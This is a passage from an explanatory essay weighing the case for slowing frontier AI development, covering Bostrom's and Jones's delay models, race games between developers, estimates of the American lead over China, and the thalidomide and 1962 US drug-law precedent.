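Bostrom also models safety tests. The decision-maker does not know how dangerous the new system is, and treats seven probabilities of catastrophe, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, and the system's chance of failing equals its remaining risk. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. A few tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent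 one. They still improve the expected result, because the decision-maker can launch early after several passes or hold back after several failures, instead of keeping to a date fixed in advance.

Bostrom notes that the gain from testing disappears if the decision-maker ignores the results. A company in a close race has a strong reason to ignore a failed test, so the testing model also supports giving an outsider the power to refuse a launch.

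People also differ in how long they can wait. A ten-year delay poses little risk to a healthy 25-year-old, but a 90-year-old probably wouldn't live through it. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. Campaigners for a slowdown seldom discuss this argument.

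### What one year costs in lives

A much simpler calculation compares the lives a year's delay would lose with those it would save. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of humanity. If a successful launch would end all those deaths, postponing it by a year would lose at most 62 million lives. Cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 1 per cent of humanity in expectation, about 83 million lives. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it cuts that probability by more than about 0.75 points. A two-year delay, the upper end of what Amodei hopes to gain, would have to cut it by 1.5 points.

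Several assumptions lie behind the 0.75 points:

- Success ends every death at once, including deaths from accidents and violence. If AI could prevent only half of them, the break-even point would fall to under 0.4 points. A slow roll-out of new treatments would mostly postpone the loss without shrinking it, because a year's delay would still shift the whole schedule by a year.
- The launch would have succeeded. If it would have killed everyone, the delay costs no lives and gives people an extra year.
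- A catastrophe kills everyone, and every death counts equally. Most of the people who die in an ordinary year are old, which matters less if a successful launch would have restored them to youth.
- The survivors lose nothing else by waiting. In fact they would also lose a year of better health and higher income, which raises the price of delay.

The calculation favours short delays more than Bostrom's formula does. If the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent and safety research removes 5 per cent of that risk each year, a year's wait cuts the risk by one percentage point. That is more than enough to justify the wait, yet Bostrom's formula favours an immediate launch. The results differ because he converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. This would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real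 number. The gap would narrow over several decades as today's population aged, but for a pause of a year or two his formula greatly overstates the deaths.

Institutions may also waste the time. Suppose a regulator has a one-in-four chance of using the year well and otherwise achieves nothing. To cut the risk by an average of 0.75 points, a well-used year must then cut it by 3 points. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent would need a well-used year to lower it to 17, which seems possible. Someone who puts it at 2 per cent should reject the delay, since even removing the whole risk would not be enough. So even if Amodei and Huang agreed completely about how competent regulators are, much of their disagreement could remain.

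### Pauses that do harm

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make things worse. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If people ignore campaigners' warnings of disaster and no disaster follows, later warnings lose credibility. A brief moratorium could also become a permanent ban, because some healthy and comfortable people will always prefer to wait a little longer.

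A pause may also move the work without stopping it. Researchers could work in secret or move to a less scrupulous country. An exemption for national security could shift development to the military, which would be less open and more interested in weapons. States that sign a treaty may cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and campaigning for a pause may persuade governments that AI is worth racing for. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. When it ends, developers can use all of that progress at once, and the sudden jump may be more dangerous than steady growth.

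Politics at home could suffer too. Badly written rules could burden companies with paperwork that does nothing about the real danger. Enforcing a ban might require surveillance and police powers that a government later uses for other purposes. A recession could make people see the world as a fight over a fixed supply of wealth. The campaign for a pause could radicalise some of its supporters and push AI companies to unite against it and sideline their own safety researchers. During the pause, people would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI without the better systems that might protect them.

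Bostrom attaches no probability to any of these dangers, and some make others less likely. A ban that nobody obeys, for example, is unlikely to end in tyranny. But the dangers do change the calculation. If the regulator wastes the year three times out of four, and each wasted year raises the catastrophe probability by one point, a good year has to cut it by 6 points instead of 3.

He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause on its own and use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a rival catches up. He worries more about a government moratorium, which could bring bureaucracy and militarisation, and about a worldwide ban, which could become permanent because development would not continue anywhere else. The option he prefers for its side effects therefore leaves the decision with the fastest developer.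 It also requires that developer to have a lead, which he currently estimates at a few months.

### People who do not exist yet

In 2003 Bostrom looked at the same problem from the impersonal view and reached a very different result. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the good lives that a surviving civilisation could support, whereas extinction would lose them all. On his figures, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, so a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

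The two papers are compatible. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. He did not conclude that delay is good in itself. On the impersonal view, the aim is to make the risk as small as possible, so a short pause that pushes development towards a more reckless country and raises the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would do far more harm than good. A pause that became a permanent ban could lose nearly as much as extinction would.

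Most people probably hold neither view in pure form, and even modest concern for later generations can change the advice a good deal. One reader of the 2026 paper worked out how long people could wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk and 5 per cent yearly progress, launching after 8.8 years gives an average of 774 years of life. Accepting a tenth less allows a wait of about 22 years, which reduces the risk at launch from 32 to 16 per cent.

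The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom was wrong to consider only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls this restriction a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it as a mere calculation. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He suggests that ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Above all, Bostrom never mentions consent, whereas Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

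Bostrom has answered similar complaints by saying that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct overall, but that it may be one part of a reasonable position and it is useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that voters and governments do far more for living citizens than for distant generations. His paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery, because a patient agrees to an operation, and if it goes wrong the patient's children are still alive.

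Another reader objected to the formula because it counts only average years of life. It therefore gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse, because the plan would at least leave survivors who could have children and rebuild.

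Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises and was never meant to show which risks are acceptable. He added that setting out to kill people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. This distinction is a stronger defence for a government that merely fails to stop a launch than for the company that carries it out.

The model also leaves out part of what living people care about. Bostrom considers love for one's children but concludes that it roughly cancels out, because young people also love parents and grandparents who may not live through a delay. That argument covers only how long relatives live. A woman of 80 may also want her grandchildren to have children, or want her language and her town to outlast her. Even someone who counts only existing people has a reason to include these wishes, since she exists now, and all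 of them weigh against risking extinction.

Critics also complain that Bostrom gives little weight to other ways to extend life, such as ordinary research on ageing. He does test a case in which death rates drop sharply before superintelligence arrives, and the best pause becomes longer, especially for people who discount the future only slightly, but he does not estimate how likely such a drop is.

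### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which he first circulated as a working paper in 2023, the economist Charles Jones starts from income instead of lifespan and asks how much risk of extinction faster economic growth could justify. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but also carries a yearly risk of ending humanity. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as six times the yearly risk is less than the growth rate. If the risk is 1 per cent, six times that is 6 per cent, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the result is 12 per cent, and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the lesson is that the decision depends heavily on the yearly risk, which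 nobody knows.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead has an upper limit, as many economists assume, the value of life rises faster as people get richer. The best plan is then to stop after about four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent.

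A second version of the model treats extinction as a one-off risk, as Bostrom does. Jones finds that if well-being has an upper limit, growth of 10 per cent justifies a risk of only 2 to 5 per cent. Even infinite income raises this to no more than about 7 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 26 to 29 per cent. Longer life and extinction both affect survival, so the gain from longer life does not shrink as people get richer.

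The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine. On this model, someone who expects AI to bring cheap software and higher incomes, but not much longer lives, should accept a risk of only a few per cent. It may be rational to accept far more if one expects AI to defeat ageing.

Jones lists some of the same gaps that Bostrom's readers found. His model treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each individual's risk of dying is the same. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Tom Houlden added pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and in August 2025 reported that an error in his code had hidden cases in which some pause is better than none.

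In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones reasons that if policymakers value a life at around $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce A.I.'s existential risk is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. An early draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. People who reject a pause because it would lead to more deaths therefore still have good reason to pay for much more safety research.

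### How much safety a year would buy

All these calculations depend on how much safer a year of safety research makes AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured this. Gan models a regulator that promises that the monthly danger will never exceed a fixed ceiling, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

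Gan's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if developers go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything, which would take about 18 months. Gan fits his model to the group's view that strict safety rules would reduce this chance to about 40 per cent, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research reduces all later danger by about 8 per cent. No policy can keep both promises if the research is less than 57 per cent as effective as that, but one can if it is at least 69 per cent as effective. Under this policy, the developer spends a year using all its computers for safety research and then resumes development. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, it can match its old pace with an eighth of its computers and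 use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe is then at most 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

Gan's timing looks like the opposite of Bostrom's, but neither recommends a pause in the era of weak models, since Gan's starting point is an AI that can already automate software engineering. Under Gan's basic assumptions, the best time to pause is at the start of the 18 months, when current models are still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. By about month 16, a very dangerous model is already in operation, so another month of pausing does more harm than good at the usual level of safety research. A later pause is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and earlier lessons go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the old knowledge is lost, the best start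 moves to about month 9.

The benefit of a pause also depends on what developers do during it. In Gan's model, a developer that stops all research and only serves more customers learns at half its usual speed. If it learned nothing, the pause would only add months of exposure to the existing AI model. A law that required companies to stop training without specifying what they should do instead could therefore miss most of the benefit.

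Demographers can count deaths, and economists can estimate what people pay for safety. Nobody has measured the probability of catastrophe, and the estimates Gan cites run from 5 to 75 per cent. There are also no measurements of how long people would live after a successful launch, how often a regulator would use a year of delay well, or how often a pause would make matters worse. How much weight future people deserve is a moral question, which measurement can't settle.

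A fixed date is a poor policy when so much is unknown. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of finding out whether a technology is dangerous. People can learn by doing, which may commit them to something harmful that they cannot undo, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who does not know what a company has learned privately gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may grow in each period. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety comes in, and the company may always go slower.

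The proof assumes that the company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gets a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Someone who trusts developers to be as careful as the public would want can reject that assumption. The proof also assumes a regulator that acts in society's interest, can enforce the cap, and can revise it as quickly as new evidence arrives.

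## Models of a race and the size of the real lead

Bostrom and Jones each model a single decision-maker who chooses when to launch AI. Real developers have rivals, and one of them may launch while a company spends an extra year on safety. Three simple models describe this problem, each with a different cause of reckless launches: competition, honest mistakes or lack of trust.

### Trading safety for speed

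In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

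A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But the team also makes disaster more likely in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

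s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams settle at a safety of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Each of the five would win only one time in five anyway, so cutting corners seldom spoils a success of its own.

The risk changes again if teams know how capable they are:

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
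|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If it took any more precautions, the runner-up could gain by skimping on safety and overtaking it.

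Adding teams can make the race safer. When µ is 10, skill matters far more than risk-taking. If teams also know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low. Less enmity always lowers the risk. Halving it in the example with five ignorant teams cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

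Frontier developers publish their test scores, so the bottom row of the table is probably closest to their situation. Some evidence also suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of personal risk. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. Players in a game have much less to lose than a company does, but the result suggests that a careful developer may become less careful once a rival passes it.

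*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies, again using the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the computing power all three could use for research to a level that suited their joint interests, development would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent. If the companies kept racing but had to use a quarter of their computing power for safety, the chance would fall only to 54 per cent. One company slowing down alone would also achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

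Gan adjusted the model so that racing companies would take 18 months, so the result isn't evidence that real companies race that fast, but it does help explain why they might. At that speed, a company accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the total danger by at least 0.083 on Gan's scale. Impatience and the fact that others bear most of the harm would together account for only 0.0075 of that, so the rest has to come from the prize for arriving first.

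Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its research findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. So a company may race harder if it knows only how strong its rivals are, but it has less reason to race if it also has their methods. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals would also read whatever they published.

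### One optimist is enough

Developers could launch a dangerous AI even if none of them cared about winning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but who each judge separately whether to act. If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous launch safe, the chance that at least one of them launches is

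1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one makes an error is 41 per cent with five developers and 65 per cent with ten. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Australia's rabbits. Many people could have released some in the mid-nineteenth century, but the country had almost none in the wild until 1859, when one landowner released a few because he thought they could do little harm.

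The formula assumes that developers make their mistakes independently. But they hire from the same universities and use similar safety tests, so they may all miss the same flaw. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a bad launch would be 10 per cent, as it is with one developer. The true figure probably lies between 10 and 41 per cent.

The same arithmetic is a problem for proposals to divide power over AI among many institutions. Suppose five bodies must all approve a launch, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one. The chance that at least one blocks it is 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A majority vote protects against both a mistaken launch and a mistaken veto by a single body, because at least three of the five would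 have to make the same mistake. With the same error rate, the chance of that is under 1 per cent.

One reply is that sensible people would correct for the curse themselves. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a developer's decision matters only if nobody else launches, which suggests that the others judged the launch unsafe. A developer that reasons this way should often hold back even when its own tests look good. In one example, where 15 people each form an impression that is right three times out of four, a person with a favourable impression should act only about 15 per cent of the time.

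This correction probably works less well for frontier AI. The fastest developer usually finishes first, so rivals that haven't launched may simply have nothing ready. To find out what they think, the developer would have to show them its evidence and ask.

### Whether trust would help

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 10. A developer that races gets 4 whatever its rival does, and one that slows down alone gets 0. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare.

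If a developer believes that its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 10 × p on average, and is the better choice when p is above 40 per cent. If there are three rivals who decide independently and all of them must slow down, p³ has to be above 0.4. The developer must then be about 74 per cent confident that each rival will slow down, so a deal among four companies requires much more confidence in each rival than a deal between two.

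In a *prisoner's dilemma*, trust doesn't help. Suppose a developer that races while its rival slows down gets 12 instead of 4. Racing is now better whatever the rival does, and a developer that is certain its rival will slow down has even more reason to race. A penalty of 3 for breaking the agreement would reduce the 12 to 9 and turn the game back into a stag hunt.

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the AI race is a stag hunt, in which a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. They describe two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use China as their main argument against binding rules, so ending the race between countries would remove that argument. Landemore and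 Tang believe that ending it requires assurance rather than coercion, with checks on each side and a witness everyone believes, and they propose a global citizens' assembly for that role.

Whether they are right depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose racing alone is worth 15 if the AI is safe and nothing if it causes a catastrophe. The shared slowdown, still worth 10, is better only if the chance of catastrophe is above one in three. A government is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if it puts that chance at 5 per cent, and in a stag hunt if it puts it at 50 per cent. Huang, who puts the risk at zero, would see little reason to slow down.

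The two sides therefore need to agree about the danger as well as trust each other. A race model from the research organisation RAND suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until governments build coordination on common knowledge of the global risks. Each government would have to know that the other takes the danger seriously, and that the other knows the same about it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if it is, a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, so two governments that would both prefer to slow down can keep racing because neither is sure the other will stop.

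### How long the lead is

A developer's or country's *lead* is how many months it is ahead of its nearest rival in capability. The most common way to estimate it is to compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of China's position.

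Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. On this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

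Other measurements put the lead somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in general capability in early 2026. In cybersecurity, which matters for the attacks Amodei fears, it found a wider gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

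Public benchmarks may misstate the gap, partly because developers can train their models on published test questions or very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. That comparison is older than Raschka's, so the gap may have changed since, but it suggests the true lead is longer than public tests indicate.

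The apparent size of the lead also depends on the test. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On that list, China appeared to have nearly caught up. Raschka's three-month figure comes from a different index, which the same company designed for comparisons over time. Tests also become too easy, so old and new models get similarly high scores. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* therefore compares models within each era and sets that era's best result to 100.

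Finally, benchmarks of public models miss whatever companies have not released. If an American company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, and Moonshot releases its own at once, the real lead is two months longer than Raschka's method shows. But Chinese companies may hold models back too. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a company can run. A company with ten times as many chips for research will progress faster than a rival with an equally good model.

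The American companies have much smaller leads over one another than over China. Apart from Opus 5.5, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 53 in Willison's October figures. A company that slowed down alone could lose its place to another American company within weeks. The United States would still lead China, but the careful company would no longer be in front. To use the national lead for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together.

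### What a slowdown would use up

If a developer works at half speed for six months, it makes three months' worth of progress. A rival that kept going at full speed has gained three months on it, which is all of Raschka's estimated lead. The general rule is

lead used up = (rival's speed − own speed) × time

where a speed of 1 means full speed. A complete pause uses up a month of lead every month. If the lead were really nine months, as the secret benchmarks suggest, the developer could work at half speed for a year and a half before its rival drew level. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work. Against a rival at full speed, each extra month costs a month of lead however the developer spreads it, so he would need a lead of 12 to 24 months.

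In Gan's model, a developer that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 per cent of its computing power takes 22.1 months to finish instead of 18. The time doesn't double because the developer's computing power keeps growing in the meantime, and the first chips it assigns to research contribute more than the last. The extra four months are still longer than the lead Raschka measured.

A three-month lead may also matter more later than it does now. Gan assumes that progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, so that a developer at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway to the goal and only three more to reach it. A rival three months behind would therefore be only halfway there when the leader finished. This makes a short lead look more useful to someone who wants to win. But a leader who pauses for three months near the end also gives up a large advantage, so the temptation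 to skip the pause is greatest when the AI is most dangerous.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the length of a lead matters mainly relative to the time that safety takes. If full precautions required a year, a leader with a three-month lead and an enmity of 1 would take only a quarter of them, but it could take them all if they required only three months. Much of the argument about China is over whether safety takes months or years.

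### The argument from China

Many opponents of a slowdown think any such plan helps China. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes two ways to win the AI race: reaching superintelligence first, or making the open-weight model everyone else builds on. He says Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections before release and the power to withdraw a faulty model do not suit open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. China is already ahead in open-weight models, and people downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese models, three billion times in six months.

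An American slowdown would be a gift to China only if China kept going at full speed and the delay were longer than the American lead. With a lead of three months, even a fairly short delay would exceed it. The winner would also have to be able to control what it built, which no lead guarantees. The argument about downloads is separate, because it concerns who may release which models and would apply even if American research never slowed.

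A government that fears losing may also stop considering how dangerous winning is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. They might do so even if they thought a Chinese victory far less bad than a catastrophe. With the values Armstrong and colleagues use, a government with an enmity above 0.2 would rather run a 20 per cent risk of disaster than let its rival succeed safely.

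Amodei also wants to stay ahead of China, but he thinks stricter controls on chip exports would protect the American lead enough to allow some slowing. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported Anthropic's support for such controls in March 2025, well before the company called for a slowdown. If a shortage of chips held China to three-quarters of its normal speed, American companies could work at half speed for a year before losing a three-month lead. The controls would have to be tighter than today's, because the measured lead already reflects the existing ones.

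In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects such a rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. A three-month lead would cover only the first delay. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it kept this up throughout. Lifland expects a six-week delay in training one new model to make only two or three days' difference, since other research goes on.

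These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the American lead is large enough, at least at first, to allow measures of the size Amodei proposes. His position also requires that measures of this size make AI safe enough, which Lifland doubts. He and his colleagues think researchers will need many years, rather than one or two, to learn how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI to help them. They think no plausible American lead is that long, so the United States needs a deal with China.

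The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race anyway, the project wants American developers to resume, going as slowly as they can without losing, while the government tries to slow China down.

This plan's weakness is its timing. On Raschka's figures, a complete pause would use up the lead in about three months if China kept going, and governments rarely negotiate an arms treaty that fast. The plan makes sense if an American pause would persuade China to negotiate, or if the attempt is worth risking an equal race. Someone who agrees with Lifland that safety takes years has good reason to take that risk, since a three-month lead would be too short to achieve safety anyway.

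### What China would have to accept

Some Chinese observers see a joint slowdown as a trap. Li Yuhua, in a commentary republished by 虎嗅网, compares it to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. In Li's account, the United States would invite China into a shared framework of model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, all based on existing American standards. China would have to accept rules that limit its ability to catch up or be blamed for refusing to make AI safe. This is Li's opinion, not the official Chinese position.

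Li also describes the race between American companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants to pause its spending but is afraid to stop first. That description could equally fit a stag hunt. Which game it is depends on what OpenAI would do if it were certain that Anthropic and Google had slowed down.

The suspicion of a trap is reasonable for some kinds of deal. Suppose that both countries agree to work at half speed while China is three months behind. China would need six months to reach the level the United States has today, so its disadvantage would last twice as long. If the deal instead capped capability at a level the United States had already reached, China could catch up within three months and the American lead would disappear. Li's objection would therefore be much weaker under a shared cap, but so would Amodei's assurance that the United States can slow down and stay ahead.

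Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. In game-theory terms, the threat makes racing less valuable to China. It works only if China believes the United States would carry it out and would end the pressure once both sides had slowed down. Otherwise the threat could increase the enmity that makes races dangerous.

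In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks a pact could work even though the two governments will never trust each other. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on brakes that each can enforce. This fits the stag hunt, where a government needs to be confident that its rival will slow down but need not believe that its rival means well. If inspectors could reliably detect a secret training run, a suspicious government might still reach the 40 per cent in the example. It would also need to hear about the run early, because with a lead of three months, a violation unnoticed until the fourth month may already have decided the race.

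## How slow institutions performed with earlier technologies

A slowdown between rivals needs inspectors whom both sides will admit, and a domestic one needs a regulator that uses the time well. People who model AI development have to guess how likely these conditions are. Earlier technologies offer some evidence, but the best-known cases became famous because something went unusually well or badly, so they are a poor guide to the average.

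### Thalidomide in two countries

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until late 1961, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts that in November of that year, the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to a wave of babies born without arms, with hands growing directly from their shoulders. West Germany had no effective drug law or oversight at the time. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that thalidomide harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and 10,000 or more worldwide.

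The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could refuse a drug if its maker had not shown that it was safe. An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the legal time limit on her decision. Doctors had also reported nerve damage in adults, which *Thalidomide-Revisited* gives as the reason the FDA did not approve the drug. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. Investigators found 17 affected children in the United States, whose mothers had got the drug abroad or from doctors who received it from the company for trials.

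The United States had more than three times West Germany's population, so four years of thalidomide sales at the German rate would have harmed about 16,000 children. If the United States had approved the drug in late 1960, it would have been on sale for only about a year before Lenz's discovery, so Kelsey probably spared a few thousand children.

When Frances Kelsey of the FDA delayed the approval of thalidomide in the United States, she did not know that it caused birth defects. She thought the evidence for its safety was poor and refused to be hurried. The delay worked partly because other countries had already approved the drug, and doctors there discovered the danger in the meantime.

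### What the 1962 law cost

Congress reacted to thalidomide with a stricter law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, the FDA no longer had a deadline, and it gained control over trials on people. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call this law a second and worse disaster. They argue that it would have done little to prevent the first and kept useful drugs from patients for six decades. Their first argument has some merit, since Kelsey had stopped the drug under the old law. But some American mothers had obtained thalidomide through trials, which the new rules did address.

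*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the classic estimate of how much the law reduced the number of new drugs. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, they introduced 16.1 a year. To test whether the law caused the drop, Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He fitted it to the years before the law and projected it forward. The model predicted that companies would have continued to introduce about 41 a year without the law. The United States also fell behind Britain, going from 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61 to about half as many in 1966–71.

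A fall in new drugs would be good news if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman checked this against evaluations by the American Medical Association. By a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 had doubtful effects or were poor value compared with an alternative, against 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share of bad drugs therefore halved, from 20 to about 10 per cent. Peltzman considered the difference too uncertain to rely on, and the money it saved too small to matter much. He put the costs and benefits for 1970 as follows:

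- Patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never reached the market.
- Weaker competition raised drug prices by another $50 million a year.
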